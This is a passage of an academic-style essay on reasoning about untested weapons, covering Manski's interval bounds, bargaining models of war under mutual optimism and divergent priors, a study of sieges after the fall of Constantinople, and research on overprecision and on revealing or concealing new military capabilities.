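A capability's chance of working in unobserved cases could be anything from 0 to 1, so its overall chance of working lies in an interval as wide as the unobserved share of cases. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, apply this reasoning to a US election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people contacted responded, and 54.4 per cent of those respondents preferred Donald Trump. Without any assumption about the people who did not respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. Pollsters report something close to 54 per cent because they assume that people who do not respond are like those who do. For a weapon never used in war, every wartime case is unobserved, so the interval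 runs from 0 to 1.

Stronger assumptions can narrow the range of estimates, but they also make the conclusion less credible. Manski calls this the *law of decreasing credibility*: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the ..." Assuming that a capability will perform in war just as it did on the test range gives a single number, but few people should believe it. Manski uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for drawing conclusions about a new case from untenable assumptions.

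Some intermediate assumptions are still useful. Suppose a weapon worked in 90 per cent of a very large number of tests, and planners think that war could lower this rate by at most 30 points and would not raise it. The chance of success, *p*, then lies between 0.6 and 0.9. In the earlier example, where settling was worth 50 and fighting was worth 10 + 80*p*, fighting is now worth between 58 and 82, so every rule favours it. If war could lower the rate by 50 points, fighting is worth between 42 and 82, and the rules again give different answers. This happens once the possible drop exceeds 40 points. Advisers who cannot agree on *p* may still agree on whether war could lower the rate by more than that.

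### What carries over to a new case

Bounds of 0 to 1 can seem absurdly cautious, since nobody believes that a bomb with a long record of successful tests might never work in war. The best argument for modelling is that physics, component tests and well-chosen analogies all provide credible information, and Dominitz and Manski themselves use the word "nihilist" for someone who disregards it.

Physical laws are the strongest support for extrapolation. Manski discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which past observations alone cannot rule out that green and blue objects will swap colours in the future. But someone who knows how colour depends on light, and assumes that the physical properties of objects stay the same, can reasonably expect green things to stay green. The penetration equations used for Fordow rest on a similar assumption, which is why they can be applied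 to a bomb that nobody has dropped there. The historian Galison describes how the designers of the first fission bombs had a working reactor to study, whereas those who turned to fusion had no controlled fusion reaction. They relied on Monte Carlo simulation to work out the consequences of physics they had learned elsewhere.

Testing components can also reveal a good deal about a weapon that nobody has fired. Suppose a weapon has five parts, and each works 99 per cent of the time. If failures are independent, all five work 95.1 per cent of the time. Even without assuming independence, the figure must lie between 95 and 99 per cent. Manski traces this kind of bound to the nineteenth-century logician George Boole. Both calculations assume that each part behaves in the finished weapon as it did alone and that nothing goes wrong where the parts meet.

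Analogies are weaker evidence, but planners can state how much they rely on them. If an older bomb succeeded in 40 of 50 wartime uses, a planner might count each use as a fifth of a trial of the new one and start from Beta(8, 2). She would expect a success rate of 0.80, but three failures in a row would lower it to 0.62. A planner who gave the old record full weight, Beta(40, 10), would still expect 0.75 after the same failures. Several rough analogies together can also narrow an interval. In Manski's example, three doctors' records put patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If their patients respond alike, the true figure must lie in all three intervals, which means between 0.5 and 0.6.

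Inference from tests works best when the unknown follows fixed rules. An opponent can change the conditions between the test and the war, and has a reason to make them worse for the attacker. If a bomb destroys 95 per cent of shallow bunkers and 30 per cent of deep ones, and the test range has equal numbers of each, the average success rate is 62.5 per cent. More tests will estimate that average more precisely, but the rate in war will be 30 per cent if the opponent moves everything into deep bunkers. Labour economists face a similar problem because they see wages only for people who chose to work, and cannot assume that everyone else would earn the same.

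A simulated opponent can choose only from the options that the modeller listed. If the list includes the deep bunkers, the simulated opponent can choose them and the model can give the right answer. But a real opponent might do something the modeller didn't think of, such as using decoys or retaliating somewhere else, which Thompson and Smith would call a "Big Surprise".

The division between fixed rules and adapting opponents is not absolute. The climate obeys fixed physical laws, yet several dozen modelling groups produce different forecasts and nobody has been able to identify the best model. Opponents also face physical limits. Iran could pour concrete over the shafts at Fordow within days, but it could not have moved the plant under a taller mountain in that time. Planners can therefore ask of each unknown whether the opponent could change it before the attack. For example, the opponent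 cannot change how deep a bomb penetrates a given rock, but it may be able to change what is beneath that rock before the bomb arrives.

### Proofs and predictions

Reasoning alone can settle some very hard questions. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, which he had made with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), he published only code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof after several independent checkers had confirmed it.

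On Beisbart and Norton's account, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a simulated war are both long chains of inference. Settling the hypothesis requires no new observations because the question is what follows from premises that mathematicians have already fixed, whereas in a war without precedent the main question is which premises are true.

Mathematicians still have to check that they proved what they meant to prove. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone could redefine the whole numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Experts can catch this by reading the definitions, but nobody can check an assumption about an opponent's next move that way.

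The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, illustrate the difference between working out what a model implies and observing what happens. In 2026 AI systems helped prove that the equations can produce infinite speeds. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had held back a result because Lean, a proof checker, had not yet verified it. No real fluid reaches an infinite speed. The proof shows what the equations imply, but only measurement can show where real fluids stop following them.

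Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI systems built on current machine-learning methods will choose better assumptions about missing data than people do. The published methods they found mostly fill gaps by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. They base their argument on that research and on statistical theory, and they did not test how recent models reason about a case with no precedent.

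## Formal models of bargaining over an unknown balance of power

Two rival governments may both lack the observations that would show how a new weapon will affect a war between them. That alone gives them no reason to fight, because the bargaining range does not change if they are equally ignorant and start from the same prior.

Suppose A has built the weapon, and both governments think A's chance of winning could be anything from 20 to 80 per cent, with every value equally likely. The average is 50 per cent, so with a prize of 100 and war costs of 10 each, both value war as if they knew the chance was 50 per cent. The bargaining range still runs from 40 to 60.

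Caution about the odds widens the range of settlements that both sides will accept. Under the maxmin rule, A assumes it has a 20 per cent chance of winning and values war at 20 − 10 = 10. B assumes A has an 80 per cent chance, so it also values war at 10. Both sides will then accept any split that gives A between 10 and 90. Maxmin favours peace here because each side compares an uncertain war with a settlement whose terms it knows.

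### When the estimates diverge

Now suppose the two governments study the same weapon and reach different conclusions. A puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent, while B puts A's chance at 40 per cent. A values war at 70 − 10 = 60 and will reject any smaller share. B thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so it values war at 60 − 10 = 50 and will not let A have more than 50. No split gives A both at least 60 and at most 50, so there is no longer a bargaining range.

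If A puts its chance at *p*A and B puts A's chance at *p*B, the range vanishes when

100(*p*A − *p*B) > *c*A + *c*B

Here the gap is 30 points and the two sides' combined losses from war are 20. If each side's loss were 20 instead, A would accept 50 and B would concede up to 60, so they could settle despite the same disagreement. The more destructive a war would be, the more the two sides can disagree and still settle.

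In the example, A gives itself a 70 per cent chance and B gives itself 60, which adds up to 130. Political scientists call it *mutual optimism* when the two sides' estimates of their own chances sum to more than 100 per cent. Disagreement in the other direction widens the bargaining range. If A puts its chance at 40 per cent and B puts A's chance at 70, A will accept 30 and B will concede up to 80. A lack of data makes both kinds of disagreement more likely, but only the optimistic kind can close the range.

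### Whether rational governments can both be optimistic

A government that sees its enemy preparing to fight should consider what the enemy might know. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, illustrate this with a dice game. Two players each roll a die and see only their own number. If both then agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. Suppose each player plans to agree only with a 4, 5 or 6. A 4 can then at best tie, so both should refuse to play with a 4. Once they do, a 5 can at best tie, so they should refuse with that too. Only the 6s remain, and two 6s tie, so both players would pay the fee and win nothing, and neither ever agrees to play.

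Suppose each state receives a secret report, good or bad by chance, on the quality of its own forces. The enemy's willingness to fight is evidence that its report was good, so each side should lower its estimate of its own chance of winning. Fey and Ramsay prove that under their assumptions this always prevents war. They consider all the circumstances in which the two states would fight. Both states can see that war is coming, so both know that they are in one of these circumstances. Averaged over them, each side must do at least as well by fighting as by settling. But the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares in a settlement, so 1 would have to be at least as large as 1 plus the costs of war, which is impossible. The result still holds if states make some errors of reasoning, such as ignoring bad news or not noticing what the absence of news implies.

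The proof assumes that the states share a prior and that either can avoid war by choosing a negotiated settlement, whose terms do not depend on which state asked for it. Fey and Ramsay chose these assumptions to separate mutual optimism from other causes of war, such as trying to get a better deal by looking tough.

Slantchev and Tarar object in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that these assumptions let one state impose peace on another that would rather fight. In their example, each side has an even chance of winning and war costs each 25, so war is worth 25 to both. The settlement gives A 80 and B 20, so B would do better by fighting. But if B stands firm, A chooses to negotiate, and B has to take its 20. Both sides know everything in this example, so their beliefs don't explain the peace.

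The proof is mathematically similar to an economic theorem about trade, under which two people cannot both knowingly expect to gain from a bet on a risky asset. Someone who dislikes the bet can decline it, but Slantchev and Tarar point out that a state facing attack can avoid war only by offering its opponent at least as much as the opponent expects from fighting.

In these models, optimism leads to war because one side gambles on a low offer. Suppose A makes B a single offer for dividing a prize worth 100, and only B knows whether its chance of winning a war is 70 per cent or 40 per cent. If war costs each side 10, a strong B accepts 60 or more and a weak B accepts 30 or more. If A offers 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If it offers 30, it keeps 70 against a weak B, but a strong B fights, and war is worth 30 − 10 = 20 to A. The low offer is better on average if A thinks the chance of a strong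 B is below 60 per cent. War therefore breaks out when A is this optimistic and B is strong.

Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this kind of model. Once B rejects the 30, A knows that B is strong and would gladly offer 60, but the rules do not allow a second offer. Fey and Ramsay compare the missing option to a hot line between the capitals. Slantchev and Tarar respond that if B could have several levels of strength, A might still be optimistic after one refusal and make another offer that is too low. They also construct a game in which A can always reopen talks before the fighting starts. This game never ends in war, but B never gets a concession, because A can keep talking indefinitely while holding what it has.

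Slantchev and Tarar are more persuasive about real crises, since few states can stop an attack merely by asking to negotiate. Fey and Ramsay's dice example still poses a difficulty for the view that both sides can go to war confident of winning.

Debs's *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* offers a way round it. A state may want to fight because it has good information about the balance of power, or because it cares enough about the issue to fight against the odds. Its enemy can see that it is eager to fight but can't tell why. If Bob sometimes plays for the thrill whatever he has rolled, his agreement to play is weaker evidence of a high number, and Alice can sensibly play with a 6. Leaders also have reason to claim that they expect a quick victory even when they don't, since this motivates troops and protects the leaders' honour, so their enemies can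 discount such claims.

Debs applies this to July 1914. When Russia ordered general mobilisation, which was certain to bring a European war, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. On his reading, Russian officials had little confidence in victory but preferred war because of their high resolve. German and French decision-makers welcomed the enemy's choice because they believed it justified their own offensive plans. The model explains how a government could stay confident after seeing that its enemy was willing to fight, though historians can dispute how confident each government was.

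### Where a common prior would come from

A *common prior* is the assumption that two parties would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. It is reasonable for Alice and Bob because they both know that a die has six equally likely faces, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a weapon that has never been used in war.

Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, dropped the assumption of a common prior. In their model, two nations bargain while they fight, and they start with different beliefs about which would win if the war were fought to a decisive end. The model predicts that later disputes are less likely to turn violent after a long war than after a short one. This makes sense if the two nations learn from the fighting, since a longer war gives them more shared evidence.

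In *The Common Priors Assumption*, Fey and Ramsay (2005) replied that rational countries can disagree even when they share the same priors. They take up Smith and Stam's case of two countries that watch a new weapon in somebody else's war. Each interprets the events using its own advisers and experience, which count as private information, so their estimates can differ. The same news can even make their estimates diverge. For example, suppose there are six equally likely states of the world, numbered 1 to 6, and A wins a war against B only in states 1 and 2. A's sources have narrowed the possibilities to 2, 5 and 6, and B's have narrowed them to 2, 3 and 5, so both give A a one in three chance of winning. Then both learn that state 3 is false. A's estimate stays at one third, while B's estimate of A's chance rises to one half.

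They also think that different priors explain too little. If education, culture and experience all count as information, it is unclear what could make two priors differ. Attributing a war to different priors is then about as informative as saying that nations fight because they like to. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*, defended their approach as a useful way to study how rational actors might settle a disagreement by fighting.

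Fey and Ramsay's objection is strongest where data are plentiful. After enough real uses of a weapon, even governments that started with very different priors come to hold similar beliefs, so a lasting disagreement would need some other explanation. Without such data, their beliefs stay apart, and if any choice between priors is arbitrary, as Gilboa and colleagues argued, two governments have no reason to choose the same one.

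The dice argument then fails at its first step. When B prepares to fight, A need not conclude that B has a secret reason for confidence, because B may have started from a different prior belief. Fey and Ramsay accept that different priors can lead to war in their framework. They also prove that every game with different priors is equivalent to one in which the players share a prior but mishandle information, and they prefer the second description. When no evidence favours either prior, however, it is hard to say which government has made the mistake.

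### Paying to learn one's own strength

The gamble that Slantchev and Tarar describe requires B to know how strong it is. The owner of an untested weapon often doesn't know this, but may be able to learn something about it in secret. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa model the choice of whether to do so in *Learning When to Fight* (2026). They mention Russia's 1999 Zapad exercises, which were held partly to assess how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be.

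At the start of the game, neither side knows B's strength, and both have the same prior about it. B can pay to learn it exactly, but A cannot see whether B has paid. A then makes one offer, which B either accepts or goes to war over.

In an invented example that uses their formulas, the prize is 100, war costs each side 10, and B's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere from 34 to 66 per cent. War is then worth between 24 and 56 to B, and 40 on average.

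If A is sure that B has not looked, it offers 40, the least that B will accept without knowing its own strength. But this offer gives B the strongest reason to look, because B is indifferent between accepting and fighting, and any news could change its choice. Half the time, B would learn that war is worth more than 40, by 8 on average, so knowing its strength is worth 4 to B.

A offers 44 if it is sure that B has looked, because a slightly better offer prevents a good share of the possible wars. In 37.5 per cent of cases, B still finds that war is worth more than 44 and fights. B gains only 2.25 from looking when it expects an offer of 44.

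So if learning costs less than 2.25, B always learns, and if it costs more than 4, B never does. In between, A cannot be certain whether B will learn. If A expected B to learn, it would offer 44, and B would not learn. If A expected B to stay ignorant, it would offer 40, and B would learn. The only stable outcome is for B to learn some of the time and A to offer something between 40 and 44.

The risk of war is highest when the cost of learning is just below the level at which B stops learning. As this cost rises, B learns less often, so A has less reason to be generous and lowers its offer. An informed B then rejects the offer more often. In the example, the lower offers raise the risk of war by more than the reduced learning lowers it, so the risk climbs from 37.5 to 44 per cent as the cost rises from 2.25 towards 4. Gibilisco and colleagues prove that this always happens when uncertainty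 is small relative to the costs of war. Above 4, B stays ignorant and accepts an offer of 40, so the risk is zero.

When uncertainty is large relative to the costs of war, wars can also begin by accident. Suppose war costs each side only 5, and B's chance of winning could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. War is worth between 15 and 75 to B, and 45 on average. A would offer 45 to an ignorant B but only 25 to an informed one. A can't predict well what an informed B will accept, so raising the offer a little would prevent few wars and would give extra to every weak B that would have accepted less.

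An informed B that finds itself weak accepts the 25, but an ignorant B expects 45 from war, so it rejects the offer and fights. A would not have offered 25 had it known that B was ignorant. When learning is almost free, B always learns, so A cannot make this mistake. Once learning costs slightly more than 0.83, B skips it a quarter of the time while A still nearly always offers 25, and the risk of war jumps from 83 to 87.5 per cent. As the cost rises further, A offers 45 more often and the risk falls.

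| Uncertainty relative to war costs | Cost of learning | How often B learns | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Below 2.25 | Always | 37.5% |
| Small | Just below 4 | 89% | 44% |
| Small | Above 4 | Never | 0 |
| Large | Below 0.83 | Always | 83% |
| Large | Just above 0.83 | 75% | 87.5% |
| Large | Just below 7.5 | 75% | 37.5% |
| Large | Above 7.5 | Never | 0 |

In this model, more uncertainty usually makes war more likely, but it can make peace more likely if the uncertainty is already large and mainly concerns B's own costs of war, such as political damage at home. The added uncertainty makes learning more valuable, so if the cost of learning is moderate, B goes from learning sometimes to learning always. It then stops rejecting low offers that it would have accepted had it known its true position. This cannot happen when the uncertainty is purely about who would win, because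 A then offers an informed B so little that learning becomes less attractive as uncertainty grows.

The exception has limited relevance to an untested weapon, which matters mostly because it affects who would win. The exception is also odd when the uncertainty is entirely about B's costs, because uncertainty then counts as large only if it could lower B's cost of war by more than both sides' average costs combined. The most warlike types of B would then gain so much from fighting that no settlement could satisfy both sides.

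The model suggests that a weapon nobody can test may be less dangerous than one its owner can test in secret at moderate cost. That conclusion depends heavily on the shared prior. If A and B start with different guesses about an untestable weapon, as in Smith and Stam's model, there can be no deal that both prefer to war, even if neither learns anything. Real tests also reveal less than B's test does in the model, because a trial at a test site does not show how the enemy would respond. Gibilisco and colleagues allow only B to learn and leave leaks and communication for later work. They suggest that B might publicise an exercise while hiding its results. This would help B in the first example, where A offers more to an informed opponent. In the second example, B would want to prove that it was ignorant, which is much harder.

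Information can raise the risk of war even when it reaches the side making the offer. In *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015), A makes an offer to B, which knows the balance of power. A starts out thinking every chance of victory from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, then receives one imperfect signal, perhaps from an exercise or a war elsewhere. If each side's costs are 10, the risk of war without a signal is 80 per cent. After bad news, A is less uncertain and offers 30 instead of 10, yet the risk rises to 84 per cent because B is now more likely to be strong enough to refuse even the better offer. Good news lowers the risk to about 67 per cent. The two kinds of news are equally likely, so on average the signal still reduces the risk in this example.

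### What bargaining leaves unexplained

In all these models, the parties adjust their offers to whatever they both know. If a new alliance visibly strengthens B, A offers B more, and the change in power need not cause a war. Gartzke (1999) concludes in *War Is in the Error Term* that nobody can predict which crises will end in war. The bargain already accounts for anything observable that affects the outcome of a war, so the remaining cause must be something the states could not observe, and researchers usually know less than the states did.

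He compares a government to an archer who allows for the wind and the distance. A good archer's remaining misses follow no pattern, because she would have corrected for any pattern she noticed. In the same way, a state that regularly offered too little would learn to offer more. Its remaining errors, some of which lead to war, would be specific to each case.

Gartzke illustrates this with a prize of $100, an even chance of victory, and a war that would cost A $20. Only B knows its own cost, which lies between zero and an upper limit of at most $50. Gartzke has A make an offer that B would just accept if its cost were average, so war and peace are equally likely. This overstates the risk of war, at least if every cost from zero to $50 is equally likely. A then does best by offering $35, which B rejects if its cost is below $15, so the chance of war is 30 per cent. Gartzke's main point still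 holds, because A cannot tell in advance whether B's cost is that low.

The frequency of war may be predictable even when individual wars are not. Gartzke accepts that researchers can identify many pairs of states that will not fight, and can study whether states that communicate their resolve credibly go to war less often. By the same reasoning, both sides know when a weapon is untested and can allow for this in their offers, but they cannot allow for a difference between their private estimates that neither knows about.

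The argument also requires states' beliefs to be correct on average. The archer meets this condition because she has seen where many of her arrows landed. A government facing the first use of a weapon has no such experience and may err consistently in one direction. If governments tend to overrate their own new weapons, wars should be more common while those weapons are untested, and a large enough sample of cases could reveal the pattern even though no single war was predictable.

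## Statistical and archival evidence on whether unknown capabilities deter or invite attack

If governments disagree most about weapons nobody has seen in action, they should fight less once a battle has shown what a weapon can do. Political scientists use the term *demonstration point* for a battle or other public use that shows this to all observers. Tchaouchev (2025) tested the idea on medieval sieges in *Learning When to Fight: Technological Diffusion and Frequency of Conflict in Medieval Europe*. This work is separate from Gibilisco and colleagues' model of the same name.

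### The cannon at Constantinople

Guns appear in European records from 1326, but for a century they did less damage than catapults. Gunsmiths then improved the powder and lengthened the barrels, and by the early 1440s their guns could reliably break castle walls. The dukes of Burgundy and a few other rulers invested heavily in artillery, but most military manuals still did not discuss it. Attackers and defenders could therefore disagree about whether the walls would hold, and both expect to win.

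In 1453 the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took Constantinople after a siege of 53 days. His army fired more than 5,000 shots from up to 70 cannon at land walls that no besieger had breached in a thousand years. The guns were no more advanced than those of western Europe, and European gunsmiths had cast some of them. But the Ottomans used them in a new way, firing three or more at once at a single point, with enough ammunition to stop the defenders repairing the walls between shots. The siege therefore filled a gap in the evidence about how to use cannon more than about their physical performance.

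News that Constantinople had fallen crossed Europe in about six months, but people who could describe the guns travelled more slowly. The first Greek refugees reached England only in 1455, long after others had reached Italy. If knowledge of the guns made sieges rarer, sieges should have declined first near Constantinople.

Tchaouchev collected 357 sieges in western and central Europe between 1443 and 1463, each with at least two sources, and assigned them to Catholic dioceses, the smallest areas with reliable borders. No record shows when each diocese learned about the guns, so he used the cost of the cheapest route from Constantinople as a proxy. He estimated it from medieval shipping records, in which a kilometre by land cost about eight times as much as one by sea. He then compared how the number of sieges changed after 1453 in dioceses with cheap routes and in those with expensive ones.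 This method, *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of any lasting difference between dioceses and of any change that affected them all equally.

His preferred model compares dioceses under the same ruler in the same year and covers only those that had at least one siege in the period. By this estimate, a diocese one standard deviation closer to Constantinople had about one siege fewer over the next decade, a fall of about 80 per cent from the average of about 1.2. Most of the fall came in the first five years, which is consistent with more distant places catching up afterwards. A simpler comparison across the whole of Europe gives a fall of about half.

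The five-year result is more robust than the ten-year one. Over ten years, the preferred estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, the loosest of the usual standards. It is not significant even at that level if sieges within 200 kilometres of each other are treated as related, or if England, Scotland and France are left out. The five-year estimate remains significant in both cases. Near and far dioceses may also have begun to diverge too early, since the more distant ones already had relatively more sieges in 1450.

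The same pattern could also have arisen if European states near the Ottomans had stopped fighting each other in the 1450s to unite against them. Tchaouchev finds little sign of this in the chronicles. In 1455, for example, the king of Naples attacked Genoa with galleys that the Pope had bought for a crusade. Tchaouchev also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis with wars in place of sieges. If neighbours had made peace, wars should also have declined near Constantinople, but he found no decline.

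People might also have learned about cannon from the French, who used them to drive the English out of Normandy and Gascony between 1449 and 1453. In two more placebo tests, he measured each diocese's distance from those campaigns. Dioceses closer to Normandy showed no measurable difference in sieges, and those closer to Gascony had, if anything, more. The end of the Hundred Years' War in 1453 brought peace to France and turmoil to England, so he repeated the analysis without either country.

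The timing of the wars on his list may also explain the pattern. A war over Milan, relatively close to Constantinople, accounts for 36 of the sieges and ended in 1454. The Wars of the Roses in England, with 26, and a long war in Prussia, with 19, began in the next year or so, much farther away. Sieges would have moved north even if nobody had learned anything about guns. Comparing dioceses under the same ruler largely avoids this problem, but it creates another. One standard deviation in cost is equivalent to about 300 kilometres by land or 2,400 by sea, and either journey took about two weeks at ordinary speeds. That delay seems too short to explain years of fewer sieges, unless detailed accounts of the guns spread far more slowly than travellers did.

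Surrenders and open battles may have replaced some of the missing sieges. Tchaouchev thinks that defenders surrendered more often once they knew what cannon could do, and his examples show commanders using guns to bargain. At Bamburgh Castle in 1464, the besiegers lined up their cannon in full view and threatened to execute a member of the garrison for every shot they had to fire at the walls. But he calls the evidence on surrenders anecdotal, and wars did not become rarer near Constantinople. He also notes that cannon gave defenders good reason to meet an attacker in the open, where the guns were too slow and inaccurate to be of much use.

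Even so, the result fits poorly with the common theory that weapons favouring the attacker make war more likely. Everyone learned from the siege that attackers had gained an advantage, yet sieges became less common.

Observers do not always learn from a demonstration, as the lack of reaction to the French campaigns suggests. Tchaouchev points out that the English had taken several of the same places 30 years earlier without modern guns, and that France had also gained a larger army and an alliance with Burgundy, so its success had other explanations. The American strategist Bernard Brodie gives a clearer example in *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons* (1953). Austrian troops fought beside the Prussians in 1864 and saw them use the needle-gun, a rifle that soldiers could reload quickly while lying down. Austria did not adopt it, and two years later the Prussians used it to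 help defeat the Austrians at Sadowa.

### Shared doubt and disagreement

Tchaouchev's result suggests that fighting declines when uncertainty does. Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, seem to find the opposite. In their data, states are on average more cautious when a war's outcome is harder to predict.

Bas and Schub's measure, *system uncertainty*, is based on the possibility that other states will join a conflict. Suppose A and B are equally strong, and a third state might join either side or stay out. If the third state is as strong as each of them, A's side could end up with a third, a half or two thirds of the total strength. If it is only a tenth as strong, A's side will have between 48 and 52 per cent whatever the third state does. Bas and Schub apply this reasoning to all the states that might matter in a conflict, giving more weight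 to the stronger ones. System uncertainty is highest when many states are equally powerful and lowest when one dominates.

Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* reports that the probability of conflict falls from 15.6 to 9.7 per cent as system uncertainty rises from the 10th to the 90th percentile, after allowing for factors such as distance, type of government, rivalry and alliances. The expected number of new conflicts per year falls from about 11 to less than 1. Higher uncertainty within a region, measured similarly, is also associated with less conflict, though in some versions of the analysis the link with the probability of conflict is not statistically significant.

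The probability falls by 38 per cent but the yearly count falls by more than 90 per cent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how one measures it. Because the number of strong states in the world changes slowly, comparing yearly totals partly means comparing a few historical periods that differed in many other ways. The conflict data include threats and shows of force as well as wars.

The apparent contradiction with the siege study mostly disappears when shared uncertainty is distinguished from disagreement. Any government can count the powerful states around it, so both sides in a dispute know that a war between them would be hard to predict. In the bargaining models, this shared uncertainty preserves or widens the range of settlements both would accept. Before 1453, by contrast, some commanders were sure that cannon would break a wall and others were sure that they would not.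 Such disagreement can leave no settlement acceptable to both sides, and news from Constantinople reduced the disagreement.

Bas and Schub's work on secret alliances supports this distinction. *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016) treats a secret ally as strength that a state knows about but its opponent does not. Conflict is more likely when a state's secret allies are more numerous or more powerful than its opponent expects. Bas and Schub thus find that uncertainty is associated with peace when both sides are aware of it, and with conflict when one side's estimate is based on something hidden from the other.

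An untested weapon can create both kinds of uncertainty. If two navies admit they do not know whether a new missile will get past a ship's defences, their shared doubt should make them careful. If each trusts the results of its own trials, they may disagree without realising it. Neither of Bas and Schub's studies measures the novelty of weapons, so they cannot show which effect is stronger when a weapon has no record. A secret ally is also an imperfect stand-in for an untested weapon, because a state knows that its secret ally exists but may know no more than its enemy about how its untested weapon will perform.

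### More certain than the evidence allows

Governments are more likely to disagree in dangerous ways if each is surer of its estimate than its evidence warrants. Psychologists call this error *overprecision*. For example, someone whose evidence supports a range of 40 to 60 gives a range of 45 to 55.

An invented example shows how this can cause a war. A and B dispute a prize worth 100, war costs each side 10, and only B knows its own chance of winning. Suppose A's evidence justifies a range of 40 to 60 per cent for that chance, with every value equally likely. A's best offer is 50, which even the strongest B will accept, so there is no war. If A is instead convinced that the range is 45 to 55 per cent, it offers 45. B fights whenever its chance is above 55 per cent, which happens a quarter of the time.

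Overprecision does not always have this effect. If the evidence justified only a range of 30 to 70 per cent, a well-calibrated A would gamble on an offer of 40, and B would fight half the time. An overconfident A would still offer 45, which lowers the risk of war to 37.5 per cent. Overprecision is most dangerous when a government that judged the uncertainty accurately would have made a safe offer.

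Schub's *Are You Certain?* offers a rough archival test, covering 44 occasions between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations when the United States could have used force. Schub collected about 850 declassified memos and meeting transcripts and scored how certain the speakers sounded from the words they used. State Department officials expressed more uncertainty than advisers from other agencies in the same crises.

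Certainty was associated with peace when the State Department was heavily involved, and with conflict when it was not. *Certainty and War* (Schub 2016) argues that this is because diplomats know most about an opponent's politics. A government that is still certain after involving them is probably right to be, and can find a deal the opponent will accept. If the president has shut them out, certainty is more likely to reflect missing information. Schub also found that a president's own combat experience changed the relationship between certainty and conflict. His explanation is that leaders who have fought have learned that their first estimates are too precise.

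His two case studies are the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the Iraq War of 2003. In the first, the president relied on the CIA's confident estimates about a popular uprising in Cuba, and in the second on the Pentagon's confident estimates about Iraq's stability after Saddam Hussein. Both sets of estimates misjudged how people would respond. Less influential advisers had voiced more doubt before the fighting began, so the errors were visible without hindsight.

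Forty-four cases is a small sample, and counting words is a crude way to measure belief, since an official may sound certain in order to win an argument. A president who has already decided to attack may also exclude diplomats because they have doubts, so the decision could explain both their absence and the confident tone of those who remain. Friedman (2025) provides more direct evidence. He tested national security officials and found that they share biases common among the general public, despite strong incentives to judge uncertainty accurately. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

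### Showing or hiding a new weapon

The owner of a new weapon can partly control what its rivals know about it. In the siege study, information spread by accident, but governments often choose whether to demonstrate a weapon. Brodie described this choice as a conflict between a weapon's *security* value, which depends on surprise, and its *demonstration* value, which depends on impressing people.

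Brodie found that governments hardly tried to keep new weapons secret for most of the nineteenth century, when naval technology was changing exceptionally fast. British engineering journals printed detailed drawings of the latest guns, and the German arms maker Krupp invited foreign artillery experts to watch its tests. By 1914 strict secrecy was almost universal. Brodie thought governments had adopted both openness and secrecy without much reflection.

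He proposed that a government should hide a weapon if an enemy who knew about it could quickly counter it. It can more safely show a weapon that greatly increases its power and is hard to counter. The most important secret about many weapons is that they exist. Once a rival knows that, further publicity gives away little unless it includes details of performance or manufacture. A display is also more impressive when the government has many of the weapons and not just a prototype.

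The atomic bomb is his main example of a weapon that a government chose to show. He considered the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki a demonstration because they were meant to make an impression on Japan, and he noted that the two bombs were the only ones that existed. The explosions showed the world that such a bomb was possible and, by his account, made the Soviet Union intensely want to copy it.

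The Allies made the opposite choice with the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell when it comes near its target. Allied ships first used it against aircraft over the sea, where no enemy could recover a shell. The Allies kept it out of field artillery until the Battle of the Bulge in December 1944, although it would have made shellfire against ground troops much more effective. Brodie thought this restraint was probably justified, given what Germany could have done to Allied bombers with a copy.

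Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, studied the same choice in long peacetime rivalries. Earlier scholars mostly held that states have little reason to reveal capabilities that depend on secrecy. Green and Long argue that revealing one can be worthwhile, and that a state is more likely to do so if it has or can build a substitute and if the rival would struggle to develop countermeasures. International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a podcast about the research, adds that the most closely guarded secrets will be unique capabilities that a rival could easily defeat. Some cyber weapons fit this description because a rival may be able to stop them by changing a few lines of code.

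The fuze fits this account fairly well, since revealing it would have given the enemy something useful to copy. The atomic bomb fits only in part, because Japan could do little to counter it but the United States had no substitute for it. The United States was also at war, and ending the war quickly could matter more than keeping a secret.

A weapon cannot deter an adversary who does not know about it. German bombers first encountered Britain's search radar when they attacked in 1940, so it had not discouraged the attack. Brodie doubted that the radar was impressive enough to have prevented war even if Britain had revealed it. A government can claim to have a secret capability without showing it, but War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that the adversary will probably not believe the claim. If states follow Green and Long's logic, rivals will tend to underestimate each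 other most where a weapon is unique and easy to counter. In the study of secret alliances, this kind of hidden strength was associated with more conflict.

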